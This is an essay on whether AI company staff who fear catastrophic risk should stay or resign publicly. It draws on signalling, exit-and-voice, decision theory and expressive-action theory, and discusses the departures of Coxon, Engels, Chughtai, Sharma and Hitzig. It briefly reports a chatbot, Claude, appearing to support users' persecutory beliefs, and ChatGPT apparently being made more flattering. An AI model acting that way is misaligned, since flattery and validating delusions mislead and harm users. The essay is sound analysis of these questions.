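In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Yair Halberstadt (2026) argues that people who care about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, should take safety jobs at AI companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, he says, so refusing a job would not slow the company down at all, and the post would go to someone just as able who does not care about that risk. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal to AI staff, applied the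 same reasoning to people who make models more capable. The commenter put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% but still advised them to stay, because their replacements would be nearly as good at the research and would care far less about the danger. Worried staff who left would also be absent if employees later had a chance to persuade their bosses to pause.

Halberstadt's plentiful applicants and Alexander's irreplaceable researchers may be different people, so the two accounts may not conflict. A company can have thousands of good applicants for a junior post and still be unable to replace the few people who know how its largest training runs work. If a team needs four months to hire and train a researcher's successor, it also loses four months of the researcher's work, however good the successor turns out to be. Hiring the successor may then leave a vacancy at a university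 group or a nonprofit.

Being easy to replace weakens both the case for leaving to slow the company and the case for staying. If an equally careful person would take over a safety researcher's job, her work adds almost nothing, and she can leave without feeling guilty about the work she leaves behind. Halberstadt's conclusion depends on the successor being equally skilled but less worried. That is plausible when most applicants care little about catastrophic risk, but less so on a safety team that recruits people because they care about it.

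### What a rival company would do

The same question applies to companies. An employee who persuades her company to hold back a model achieves less if a competitor releases a similar one the following week. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week of restraint lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to go first even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

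How much one company's pause achieves depends on its lead. If the leading developer is three weeks ahead and stops for two months, the most advanced AI in the world arrives about three weeks later, because the second company then takes the lead. The delay may be longer if the second company was copying the first or racing to catch it. Restraint can also spread to competitors. CA23 (2026) grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

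An act that influences several companies at once mostly avoids this problem. A law or a shared testing standard could cover models at more than one company, whereas a researcher who fixes a flaw in one company's model does not affect another company's.

### An illustrative calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. A safety researcher wants to keep a model with a particular dangerous flaw from being released this year, and for now only her company is close to building one. The table shows how many percentage points each choice would take off the probability of release, compared with leaving silently for a job outside AI. If she leaves publicly, she issues a warning and goes to work for an outside evaluator.

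| | The company hires someone less careful | The company hires someone just as careful | The company leaves the job empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay: her testing work | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Stay: her objections in meetings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total if she stays** | **3** | **0** | **8** |
| Leave: her public warning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave: her work for the evaluator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total if she leaves** | **2.5** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

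She does slightly more good by staying if her replacement would be less careful. If the replacement would be just as careful, all else equal, she does more good by leaving. If the company would not replace her at all, she does much more good by staying.

Adding a rival can also reverse which choice is better. Suppose that half the times her company holds back, a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. In the first column, staying now takes off only 1.5 points, because her testing and objections affect one company. If her warning and her work for the evaluator influence both companies, leaving still takes off 2.5 points and becomes the better choice. If they influence only her former employer, leaving takes off 1.25 points and staying remains slightly better.

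The table leaves out what she would lose personally and whether she could reverse her decision. She can stay now and leave next year, but a company is unlikely to take back someone who has denounced it. That favours waiting when she is unsure. But the same argument will apply next year, and she will never leave if she accepts it every time.

### Why a costly warning is easier to believe

The figure for her public warning depends on whether anyone believes her. Outsiders know that a departing employee may want attention or have a grudge, and they usually can't check her claims about confidential work. A costly signal helps because it is a bigger sacrifice for someone who is faking. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model of education, in which a degree impresses employers because it is harder for less able people to earn. Similarly, giving up shares in an AI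 company is easier for a person who expects AI to bring disaster than for one who is only pretending to, because the first has less use for them.

A large financial penalty for speaking out makes each warning more convincing but suppresses most of them. Suppose 100 employees want to publish a warning, and 50 of them believe it while the other 50 want attention. If there is no penalty, all 100 speak, and an outsider should give any one of them a 50% chance of being sincere. If speaking means forfeiting $1 million in shares, perhaps 20 believers and one attention seeker go ahead. The outsider should now put the chance of sincerity at 20 in 21, or about 95%, but the public hears only 21 warnings, and 30 believers keep quiet.

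For someone who does speak out, a visible sacrifice can add enough credibility to be worth making. Suppose a researcher values a delay at $1 billion, counting the benefit to everyone she cares about. A warning that costs her nothing has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the delay, while a warning for which she visibly gives up $1 million has a three in 1,000 chance. The sacrifice raises C by $1 million and pB by $2 million, so she should prefer to make it, even if she has no wish to make a statement or avoid complicity. Jacob Coxon thought that forfeiting his Anthropic shares made him more credible.

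When a researcher gives up equity to resign in protest, her sacrifice is evidence that she believes what she says, but people also sacrifice fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Outsiders have to be able to see how much she gave up, and they rarely know the size of anyone's equity grant. They also have to subtract what she gains by leaving, so her resignation shows very little if she joins a rival at higher pay.

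Someone who makes no sacrifice may still be sincere. The Google DeepMind researcher in the 2025 discussion told critics that they were welcome to be suspicious, but should remember that a person may decline to make a sacrifice because she thinks it would do harm.

### Alexander's case against quitting

Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, published in autumn 2026, turned these questions into a public dispute. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under the definition Zvi quotes, companies, countries and employees who take the danger of AI seriously should each stop, whether or not the others do. For employees this means quitting, even if they work on safety and even if they think their company behaves better than its competitors.

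Alexander distinguishes two broad ways the arrival of superhuman AI could go well. In Plan A, governments agree to a general halt or slowdown. The name comes from a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as centred on a joint US and Chinese system for regulating AI. In Plan C, there is no such agreement, and the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

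Alexander starts from the premise that Plan A is better but will probably not happen, so Plan C worked in many of the futures where humanity survives. Zvi accepts this, given how uncertain the situation is, and calls it Alexander's strongest point.

The next premise is that Plan C needs companies full of people who understand the danger, so calling on those people to leave would damage it. Zvi agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed that advice, but he doesn't think it's obvious that one more resignation, or ten, does any harm. He expects reasonable forms of protest to help Plan C as well as Plan A. The disagreement is about marginal effects, meaning the effects of a small change from the current situation. For example, two nurses resigning over an unsafe ward might get the ward fixed, even though the hospital would collapse if all its nurses resigned.

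Alexander also believes Plan C has a good chance of working. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, he said that a really good version would work at least 90% of the time. He had started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of disaster and cut it by a little more than half, because a world with such a version would be much better than the one he expects. Habryka found it extremely hard to believe that one side could solve alignment alone with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months. The lead may be even shorter, since CA23 argues that on current form Anthropic will have less than a month to spend.

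The disagreement about Plan C matters more than it may seem. Let q be the probability of a general pause, a the chance that things go well if there is one, and s the chance that they go well if there isn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is qa + (1 − q)s. If a resignation raises q by a small amount Δq and lowers s by a small amount Δs, it improves the overall chance when

Δq × (a − s) > (1 − q) × Δs

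Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 20% and a is 95%. If s is 70%, the overall chance of disaster is 25%, which matches Alexander's estimate. To break even, the resignation must then add 3.2 points to the chance of a pause for every point it takes off s. A pessimist who puts s at 10% needs it to add only 0.94 points. They could agree on what a resignation would do and still disagree about whether it was worth it. If Zvi is right that Δs is zero or negative for the next few departures, neither faces a trade-off.

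In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the idea that the careful companies should race because they are careful. He compares Plan C with openly nationalist calls for American dominance in AI. He argues that the tone is very different, but supporters of both reason that AI is dangerous and they are the good guys, so they must build it first. Staff at every company can reason this way. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto portrays the industry as a chain of firms, each founded to stop an earlier one from winning, that together produced the race they all say they fear. If that is right, an employee who stays because her company is the best of them should consider how many people at its competitors are staying for the same reason.

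### Do public resignations work?

Zvi thinks quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works. The best evidence that it has a small effect is Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, the press reported its terms, and OpenAI dropped them. This sequence is easy to trace, though a journalist and leaked documents were essential to it. The outcome was a change to contracts, and OpenAI kept building models.

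The effects of Coxon's resignation were far larger and are harder to trace. Alberto reports that 140 million people had viewed Coxon's post by the following day, though the figure counts views, not people. Zvi calls him the "tipping point" after which other employees became willing to say what they thought. Soon afterwards, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI expressed support.

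But Zvi, in *The Curve Bends You*, credits the change of mood among lab staff, politicians and the public to Coxon together with the Hugging Face attack and surrounding events. In July, before Coxon resigned, 1,224 staff at frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if necessary, which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who were already worried, and we can't know what would have happened in September without him. His warning might have had little effect a year earlier, and someone else might have set off the same reaction a month later.

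Zvi also rejects the claim that helping to build dangerous AI is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. His objection is moral, so evidence that others would fill the role doesn't refute it. Few people would excuse a getaway driver even if the gang would have found another one. Whether someone else would do the work still matters to a person deciding purely on results.

The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans suggest, as Zvi himself says, and he agrees that people should prepare for Plan C. Alexander says in his follow-up that he is in touch with organisers on both sides. He advises anyone who does quit to "make a splash" as Coxon did, but says they should first consider threatening to quit unless they get what they want. Halberstadt, who wants people to take the jobs, recommends that they publicly announce their red lines before they start. If the company crosses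 one, they can resign, ideally together with colleagues, which he thinks would influence the employer and the public far more than never having applied.

### What easy exit does to an organisation

In his 1970 book, Hirschman warned that when people leave, an organisation can lose those most likely to push it to improve. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, and they were the same people who would have complained loudest if they had been stuck with the trains. The railways could live with the lost revenue because the state supported them. He saw the same danger in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

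Safety researchers at AI companies resemble those customers because they notice problems early and other employers want them. If the most worried tenth of a safety team leaves each year, the average member becomes less worried, and managers hear fewer objections even if they change no policies. These departures could lead to more, since the next most worried person now has fewer allies. OpenAI's AGI safety group had shrunk by 2024, which may be an example, although headcount alone cannot show whether those who stayed became less willing to object.

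Unvested shares slow this process by making it expensive to leave. They may keep critics at the company, but they also give those critics a reason to avoid being fired, so employees who stay only for their shares don't speak up much.

Hirschman argued that managers listen to complaints partly because the person complaining might leave. Her complaints carry less weight if everyone knows she never will, so she has the most influence while she is still there and willing to leave. He therefore did not conclude that people should always stay.

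Leaving also works differently for an AI researcher than for a railway customer. A customer who switches to trucks no longer has to care how the trains run, but a researcher who thinks her company may cause a catastrophe remains exposed to it wherever she works. She therefore has a reason to keep pressing the company after she leaves, though as an outside critic who can no longer read its internal test results.

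### Quitting only if others would

One participant in the 2025 discussion worked at Anthropic on making its models more capable. He called the world's approach to AI extremely reckless and said he was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. Yet he thought his work was probably good on balance because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though he counted any speeding up of AI progress as a downside. He said he would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt as he did, but he did not think they did.

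His position makes sense once we stop treating other people's choices as fixed. Suppose 300 worried researchers work at three companies, 100 at each. If all 300 leave, progress slows substantially. If nobody leaves, the race continues with Anthropic, the company he prefers, near the front. If only Anthropic's 100 leave, the race continues and Anthropic falls behind. He appears to rank these outcomes from best to worst in that order, so leaving is a good idea only if researchers at the other companies leave too.

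The researchers could leave together by each promising to go if the others do. His remark suggests a different idea, which some decision theorists defend. If the other researchers are weighing the same considerations in the same way, they will probably reach the same conclusion, so he should choose as if for all of them and compare 300 departures with none. A critic would reply that his resignation doesn't cause anyone else's, so he should count only its own effects. This objection has some force when the people involved have never met and may differ in ways he can't see.

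He accepted the principle but denied that it applied, because he thought that rival companies had no sizeable group whose decisions depended on reasoning like his. He said he was playing against "defect-bot", the name used in computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma for a simple program that cheats every time. In that game, two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperating with defect-bot gains nothing, because its choice has no connection with yours.

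That factual claim could be wrong. If all 300 researchers would leave once enough others did, but each thinks the rest would not, all 300 stay. The July 2026 letter showed that worry was common at several companies, which is some evidence against his estimate from a year earlier. It did not show that there were any conditions under which the signatories would resign. They asked for the ability to slow down later, and a person can sign that while intending to work on the next model in the meantime.

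### Chughtai and Engels

Two departures from Google DeepMind help to test whether leaving can be a way to seek influence. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai worked on AGI safety there, and both publicly explained why they left in September 2026, within days of Coxon. DNA India (2026) quotes their posts.

Engels left in late August to join the evaluator METR, before Coxon resigned, and announced his reasons on 12 September, after Coxon's resignation. He had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of his friends and family found the move strange. He said he moved because of the danger from AI systems that help to build more capable versions of themselves. He thought there was a real possibility of serious harm within five years. At METR he planned to study how AI systems come to behave in ways their makers did not intend, whether existing safety measures work,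 and whether the industry is making enough progress on alignment.

Engels took a job at METR, a nonprofit, where he would examine the work of several AI companies, so his influence no longer depends on one company's lead over its rivals. He also gave up a good deal to go there, since a nonprofit has no shares to offer. If he had only wanted nothing more to do with AI companies, he could have gone to a university or a bank. His choice fits an instrumental reason well. It would also fit an identity-based reason if he wanted to be independent of the companies and thought he could be most useful at METR.

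It is harder to say whether the move increased his influence. METR might have hired someone nearly as good, and Google DeepMind has one fewer safety researcher who would rather slow down. An evaluator also needs people inside the companies who will answer its questions. METR lost one such contact when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, and it would have fewer contacts if everyone who shared its concerns went to work for it.

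Chughtai announced his resignation on 14 September. He opened his post by saying that he "too" was extremely concerned, linking it to the earlier warnings. He said that in his next role he would help more people work on reducing the risk of catastrophe. If he brings in two capable researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field, he will have more than replaced himself.

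## Acting to say something, whether or not it works

An employee who expects nothing to change may still sign a letter or resign because of what the act expresses. This motive is the E in the rule. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky set out the best-known theory of it, which is about elections, in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*.

### Why a small chance favours expression

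A shopper who chooses the cheaper of two cars gets that car, but a voter's choice affects who wins only if the count is close enough for one vote to decide it. According to Wikisum's book notes, *Brennan and Lomasky Democracy and Decision*, Brennan and Lomasky argue that there is therefore no logical reason to expect people to vote for whatever makes them richest. People may instead vote to express their ethical or ideological principles.

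Brennan and Lomasky write h for the chance that one vote is decisive, which is the p of the rule pB + E + I > C. Suppose a voter would be better off by an amount B if a proposal failed, but would get satisfaction worth E from voting for it. She gets the satisfaction for certain, because it comes from casting the vote. She loses B only if her vote is the one that passes the proposal, so her expected loss is hB. She votes for the proposal when

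E > hB

Imagine a town voting on a tax to protect a nearby wood. The tax would cost one resident $1,000. She never goes to the wood, but siding with nature is worth $5 to her.

| Chance that her vote decides | Expected cost of voting yes | Value to her of voting yes | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (she decides alone) | $1,000 | $5 | No |
| 1 in 10 | $100 | $5 | No |
| 1 in 200 | $5 | $5 | Either |
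| 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | $5 | Yes |

If everyone in a large town is like her, the tax passes by a large margin, and each resident pays $1,000 for something that none of them would have chosen alone. This is a logical argument, and Wikisum notes that Brennan and Lomasky did not claim to prove it with data.

The result also depends on what B includes. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) summarises the theory in terms of individual interest. One vote is very unlikely to affect the voter's own interests, so those interests should matter less to her at the polls than in the shops. If she cares about everyone in the country, Zach Barnett's defence of voting applies instead, so hB does not become negligible in a large electorate and E need not dominate. According to *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), a blog post on the philosopher Toby Ord's work, Ord similarly argues that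 the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion.

### Signing a letter

Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of shares in her company and expects a one-year halt to AI development to cut their value by 10%. A colleague asks her to sign an open letter calling for a halt. She would pay $500 to put her concern on record, and she thinks her signature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the halt. Her expected financial loss from signing is $2, so she signs. She wouldn't order the halt herself if she could, because she would lose $200,000.

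Many people may sign a letter without being willing to make the sacrifices its demands would require of them. The July 2026 staff letter, for example, does not show how many signatories would accept a large fall in the value of their shares.

The same reasoning can keep a committed person from signing. A researcher who would gladly give up $200,000 for a halt may refuse to sign because one paragraph exaggerates, or because she dislikes some of the other signatories. If her name almost certainly won't affect the result, she has little reason to accept wording that embarrasses her.

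Both examples leave out the benefits to other people. If the researcher values a halt at $1 billion, counting everyone who might benefit, a one in 100,000 chance of bringing it about is worth $10,000 to her. That is 20 times what she would pay to put her concern on record, so she has good reason to sign for the sake of the result, even if one paragraph is clumsy. Her estimate of the chance is less certain than a voter's, though. There is no set number of signatures a letter needs, so no argument like Ord's can establish a minimum for that chance.

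### Why anyone would pay so much to express a view

In an election, the expected loss from voting against your own interests is hB, which shrinks as h does. But a researcher who resigns the day before $180,000 of shares vest forfeits them whether her chance of changing anything is one in ten or one in a million. If hB is close to zero and she has no identity-based reason to leave, she resigns only if E is more than $180,000. Brennan and Lomasky's theory works best for acts that require almost no sacrifice, and few people would give up $180,000 just to express a view.

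One answer is that expression can be worth more when the person gives up more for it. Pilgrims sometimes walk to a shrine when they could take the bus, because the walk is part of what they want to express. The philosopher Robert Nozick noted in his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, that an act's risks can themselves give it a meaning, perhaps that of being courageous or foolhardy. A researcher might value signing a letter at $500 but resigning in protest at $250,000, because resigning commits her in a way that a signature does not. She would then resign and give up the $180,000. If resigning cost her $2 million, she would do it only if its expressive value rose by at least another $1.75 million, and at some point that value will surely stop rising enough to match the cost.

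Jacob Coxon's conduct after he left Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation well. He first said he would donate the value of his OpenAI shares if he thought it would change anything, and he later pledged it because people ridiculed him. Someone who valued the sacrifice for what it expressed would not have set that condition.

People who resign may also overestimate p. Employees have all heard of Coxon, but probably not of anyone whose farewell post got 40 views. If a researcher thinks she has one chance in 100 of delaying a release when the true figure is one in 100,000, she may resign for an instrumental reason that rests on a mistake. Nozick suggested that when people persist with an act despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they claim for it, they are probably doing it for its symbolic meaning. By that test, a researcher who learns the true figure and withdraws her resignation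 was trying to delay the release. If she resigns anyway, she probably had another reason, although someone who values the delay in the billions could resign at one in 100,000 on instrumental grounds alone.

The motive may also be identity-based. Suppose a contract barred the researcher from ever telling anyone why she left. She would lose most of the expressive value of leaving, but she would still have stopped doing work she thought was wrong. If she would still leave, she did not need to express anything to have a reason to go.

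I think the theory does better once we separate the decision to leave from the decision to explain it.

Once a researcher has decided to leave, for whatever reason, publishing a letter usually requires giving up little more, and the theory can explain the letter as easily as it explains a vote. OpenAI's exit agreement before mid-2024 was an exception, because under it a researcher could lose more by criticizing the company than by leaving.

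### Expressing a view and signalling one

A signal works only if it changes what somebody believes. When Coxon pointed to the Anthropic shares he had forfeited, he wanted the sacrifice to influence his listeners. Axios contrasted him with earlier researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

Expression can succeed without changing anyone's mind. At a memorial service, people read out the names of the dead to an audience that already knows them. The readers would be puzzled to hear that the reading had failed because nobody learned anything.

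Persuading the public and expressing a view call for different behaviour. An employee who wants to persuade should be specific, offer evidence and repeat her case to anyone who hasn't heard it. If she wants to express a view, she may be satisfied with saying it once, to people who already agree, in words that outsiders find obscure. Most public acts of dissent do some of both, and readers can often see both aims in the text.

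### Symbolic protest

Philosophers have asked whether it makes sense to protest with no hope of success. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, a 1979 essay by Thomas Hill, describes a case in which the wrongdoers will not listen, the protester takes a risk, and the long-range effects on others may be minimal or include as much harm as help. Some people admire the protester and say that one cannot stand by in silence, while others think she is foolish. Hill observed that the critics' view is easy to understand, since people who hold it judge acts by their probable consequences, but that the admirers' view needs explaining.

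His explanation is that people can reasonably care about what they are associated with. Someone who stays silent when her group does wrong may seem to accept it. If she denounces the wrong, she dissociates herself from it and sides with the people it harms, even if the wrong continues.

Wanting to dissociate oneself from a model helps explain why people take actions that require personal sacrifice. An engineer who signs a letter against a model and then goes back to training it has not dissociated herself from it very convincingly. Signing a letter may not be enough, and she may have to refuse the work or leave.

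Nozick's defence was more general. In standard decision theory, an act gets its value from what it causes or might cause, as in the term pB. Nozick argued that an act can also get value from what it symbolises, which he called symbolic utility. For example, a person who treats people with respect puts herself "on the side of" what she values, and this becomes part of her reason for doing it.

Nozick pointed out that a one-tenth chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, and may not symbolise the goal at all. He also thought that cutting the instances of an evil from one to zero can mean more to people than cutting them from two to one. An engineer who reduces her work on a dangerous model from five days a week to one has withdrawn most of her labour, but she may feel she has expressed nothing until she stops entirely.

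*Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) argues that symbolic utility belongs in a theory of rational choice, though some economists might object that the theory has no room for it. The argument is that symbolic utility is similar enough to something Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of decision theory, already had to allow for in a 1926 essay: propositions whose truth matters to a person apart from its consequences.

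Nozick thought that consequences should sometimes outweigh symbolic reasons. He warned that people perform some acts with terrible consequences because the meaning appeals to them. He suggested that some drug enforcement is like this, since it symbolises reducing drug use whether or not it does so. He advised looking for another act that is almost as satisfying symbolically and does less damage. A safety researcher who expects her resignation to leave a dangerous model untested could refuse one task or sign a letter instead. If only leaving would express what she means, she has to weigh expressing it against the harm the model might do to others.

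### The charge of self-indulgence

Hill also reported the less friendly view that the motive for symbolic protest is "simply a self-righteous desire to be, or appear, morally 'pure'". The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this charge in a 1976 essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. He contrasted a person who acts out of concern for others with one who focuses on his own goodness, as when a man thinks about how generous he is being instead of what his friend needs.

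Williams argued that refusing to do whatever has the best consequences does not in itself make a person self-indulgent. Calling a protester self-indulgent is a claim about a particular motive, so a critic has to show that the protester had it. Suppose two researchers resign over the same release, with identical results. One keeps thinking about the people the model could hurt, and the other about how she will feel when she tells her friends. Only the second could fairly be called self-indulgent.

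Outsiders can't read these thoughts, but they can ask what each researcher would do if she had a better option. Suppose either could stop the release by sending an anonymous report that she would never get credit for. If she cares about the people at risk, she would send it, and she might well keep her job. Choosing to resign publicly instead, knowing that the release will go ahead, would put her own role above their safety.

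When no such option exists, the objection is much weaker, because the protester isn't putting her own feelings ahead of other people's safety. A critic can still say that her protest does harm, for instance by making managers suspicious of the safety staff who remain, but that objection is about consequences and applies equally to sincere and vain protesters. Vanity can also lead an employee to stay, because she enjoys thinking of herself as the only responsible person there.

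### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026, before going in to work for the last time. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, which reproduces the letter, he added that he had not expected it to spread so widely and "just wished to say goodbye honestly, lovingly".

Most of the letter fits that description. Sharma addressed it to his colleagues, thanked them for their kindness and listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that the world was in peril not only from AI but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He said he wanted to work in a way that felt "fully in my integrity", which is closer to an identity-based reason. He also hoped to study poetry, and he ended the letter with a William Stafford poem about following a thread that other people find hard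 to see.

Only a few of Sharma's lines look like an attempt to persuade. He warned that human wisdom must grow as fast as human power, but didn't recommend any specific action. He also wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In a footnote to that line, he named two internal documents in which he had discussed the matter in more detail, including one on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He said he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented him.

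Many readers found this frustrating. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "poetry-laden". Gizmodo wondered whether Sharma would become a whistleblower, quoted his plans for a poetry degree and wished him luck. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It* complained of "zero specifics" and mocked him for leaving to practise courageous speech when he could have practised it in his job. In *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*, Benjamin Bartee, a journalist hostile to the AI companies, accused Sharma of self-indulgence and of collecting "cheap brownie points" without taking the risk of disclosing what happens inside the company.

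The letter worked poorly as a signal, because readers took different messages from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* read Sharma as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) described a moral resignation and said of the letter, "It does not accuse. It laments." The headline of Agarwal (2026), *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry*, presented the resignation as a career change.

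But the critics were judging Sharma's farewell to colleagues as if it were a report to the public. Any colleagues who had read the two documents would have known what he meant by "pressures". In January he and his co-authors had also published detailed evidence about one of his concerns, in a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Agarwal reports that the study found serious risks of users becoming overly dependent on AI, and that in some conversations Claude had appeared to support users' beliefs that others were persecuting them.

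This defence only partly holds, because Sharma chose to post the letter publicly, and a sentence about pressure inside a leading AI company was bound to interest strangers. The agreements kept him from sharing the documents, but outsiders don't know whether they also kept him from saying in general terms what kind of pressure he meant.

Sharma's behaviour after his letter is better evidence of his aims than the letter. Podcasts and news programmes invited him to appear, but he announced a period of silence instead. Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes a separate, earlier post in which he said he would move back to the UK and "become invisible for a period of time". Someone trying to change Anthropic's conduct would have had good reason to accept at least one invitation. Sharma seems to have said what he wanted to say, and Nozick suggested that the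 value of expressing an attitude can depend on how recently a person has expressed it.

None of this shows that he resigned in order to write the letter. He told his colleagues he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. A person who has finished his projects and wants to study poetry gives up less by leaving than someone who loves the job, so even a small E may have been enough to outweigh what he gave up.

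### Zoë Hitzig's essay

Hitzig left OpenAI on the same Monday that Sharma left Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), and published her reasons in the *New York Times* that week. In her essay, which also appeared as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she feared that OpenAI would come under growing financial pressure to break its own rules for ads in ChatGPT. Those rules said that ads would be clearly labeled and would not influence answers, and she expected the first ads to follow them.

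To support the forecast, she described how Facebook's promises to give users control over their data and a vote on policy changes eroded under an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She also cited reports that OpenAI was already trying to maximise its daily users, likely by making ChatGPT more flattering.

Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else, much as US telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural telephone and broadband service. OpenAI could keep the advertisements but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over how the company uses conversations. The third option was for a trust or cooperative to control users' data on their behalf. She cited MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether to share their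 health records with researchers.

A reader can assess almost all of this without trusting Hitzig, because it rests on public facts and an argument about incentives. Unlike Coxon, she did not need to give something up to be believed. Resigning probably helped her get published, since a newspaper is more likely to print an essay on advertising policy by someone who has just quit over it. Few companies would have let an employee publish that essay and keep her job.

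The expressive part comes near the beginning, where Hitzig wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create, but had slowly realised that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". This explains why she no longer wanted to be there, though it adds nothing to the case for a surcharge or a cooperative.

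Journalists understood her objection much more consistently than Sharma's. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* highlighted the risk of manipulation and her doubts about OpenAI's promises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted her concrete warning with Sharma's "vague, unnamed crisis", but added that it wasn't clear anyone was hearing it. If nobody at OpenAI was, her proposals had failed in their purpose, but her account of why she had stopped believing in the job would have mattered just as much to her.

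## Acting to remain a certain kind of person

An employee may refuse work even if the refusal changes nothing and nobody ever hears of it. The value of that refusal to her is the I in the rule. Economists explain this value in two main ways. Some think people gain by behaving as members of their group should, and others think people look to their own behaviour for evidence of what they are like. Philosophers have asked instead whether someone should refuse to take part in a wrong that will go ahead without her.

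### Social categories and how they prescribe conduct

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added a person's sense of self to the standard economic account of choice. In their model, the utility of a person j is

U_j = U_j(a_j, a_−j, I_j)

where a_j is what she does, a_−j is what everyone else does and I_j is her identity, or self-image. Her self-image depends on several things:

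I_j = I_j(a_j, a_−j; c_j, ε_j, P)

Here c_j stands for the social categories in which she places herself and others, ε_j for her own characteristics, and P for the prescriptions, or ideas about how people in each category should look and behave. She gains when her conduct fits the prescriptions for her category and loses when it doesn't.

In Akerlof and Kranton's model, people follow norms mostly to preserve their idea of themselves, whereas economists often assume that people do so because others will punish them if they don't. A researcher who sees herself as an honest scientist would damage that self-image by falsifying a test result, even if she were certain that nobody would catch her.

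Other people's behaviour can also affect a person's self-image. Akerlof and Kranton describe a power plant where male coal handlers tossed a female colleague back and forth and jokingly tried to push her onto a conveyor belt. She was studying the plant and concluded that working beside a woman made the men feel less like men. Something milder could happen at an AI company when a researcher resigns for reasons of conscience. A colleague who stays may see herself as a less responsible person than before, and may resent the researcher who left.

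The model can fit almost any behaviour if theorists choose the categories after seeing it, so it needs independent evidence about which groups matter to people. Psychologists have found that even trivial groups can matter. When experimenters randomly labelled people "even" or "odd", people gave more rewards to others with their own label, although their choices were anonymous and they had nothing to gain.

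### Loyal colleague and responsible scientist

A person can belong to several categories that prescribe opposite acts. Akerlof and Kranton cite a study of female trial lawyers whose trainers told them to act like "Rambo". One partner said she had become a lawyer by squeezing the female part of herself into a box and putting on the lid.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company discovers a week before a release that a colleague's safety test was broken, so the model's pass means nothing. He asks her to keep quiet until after the launch, when he can repair the test without being blamed. She thinks of herself as a loyal colleague who wouldn't expose a teammate, but also as a responsible scientist who wouldn't let an invalid result stand. The table uses invented values to show how each choice would affect her self-image.

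| | As a loyal colleague | As a responsible scientist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | +$10,000 | −$50,000 | −$40,000 |
| Report the broken test | −$40,000 | +$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Give him until tomorrow to report it himself | −$5,000 | +$15,000 | +$10,000 |

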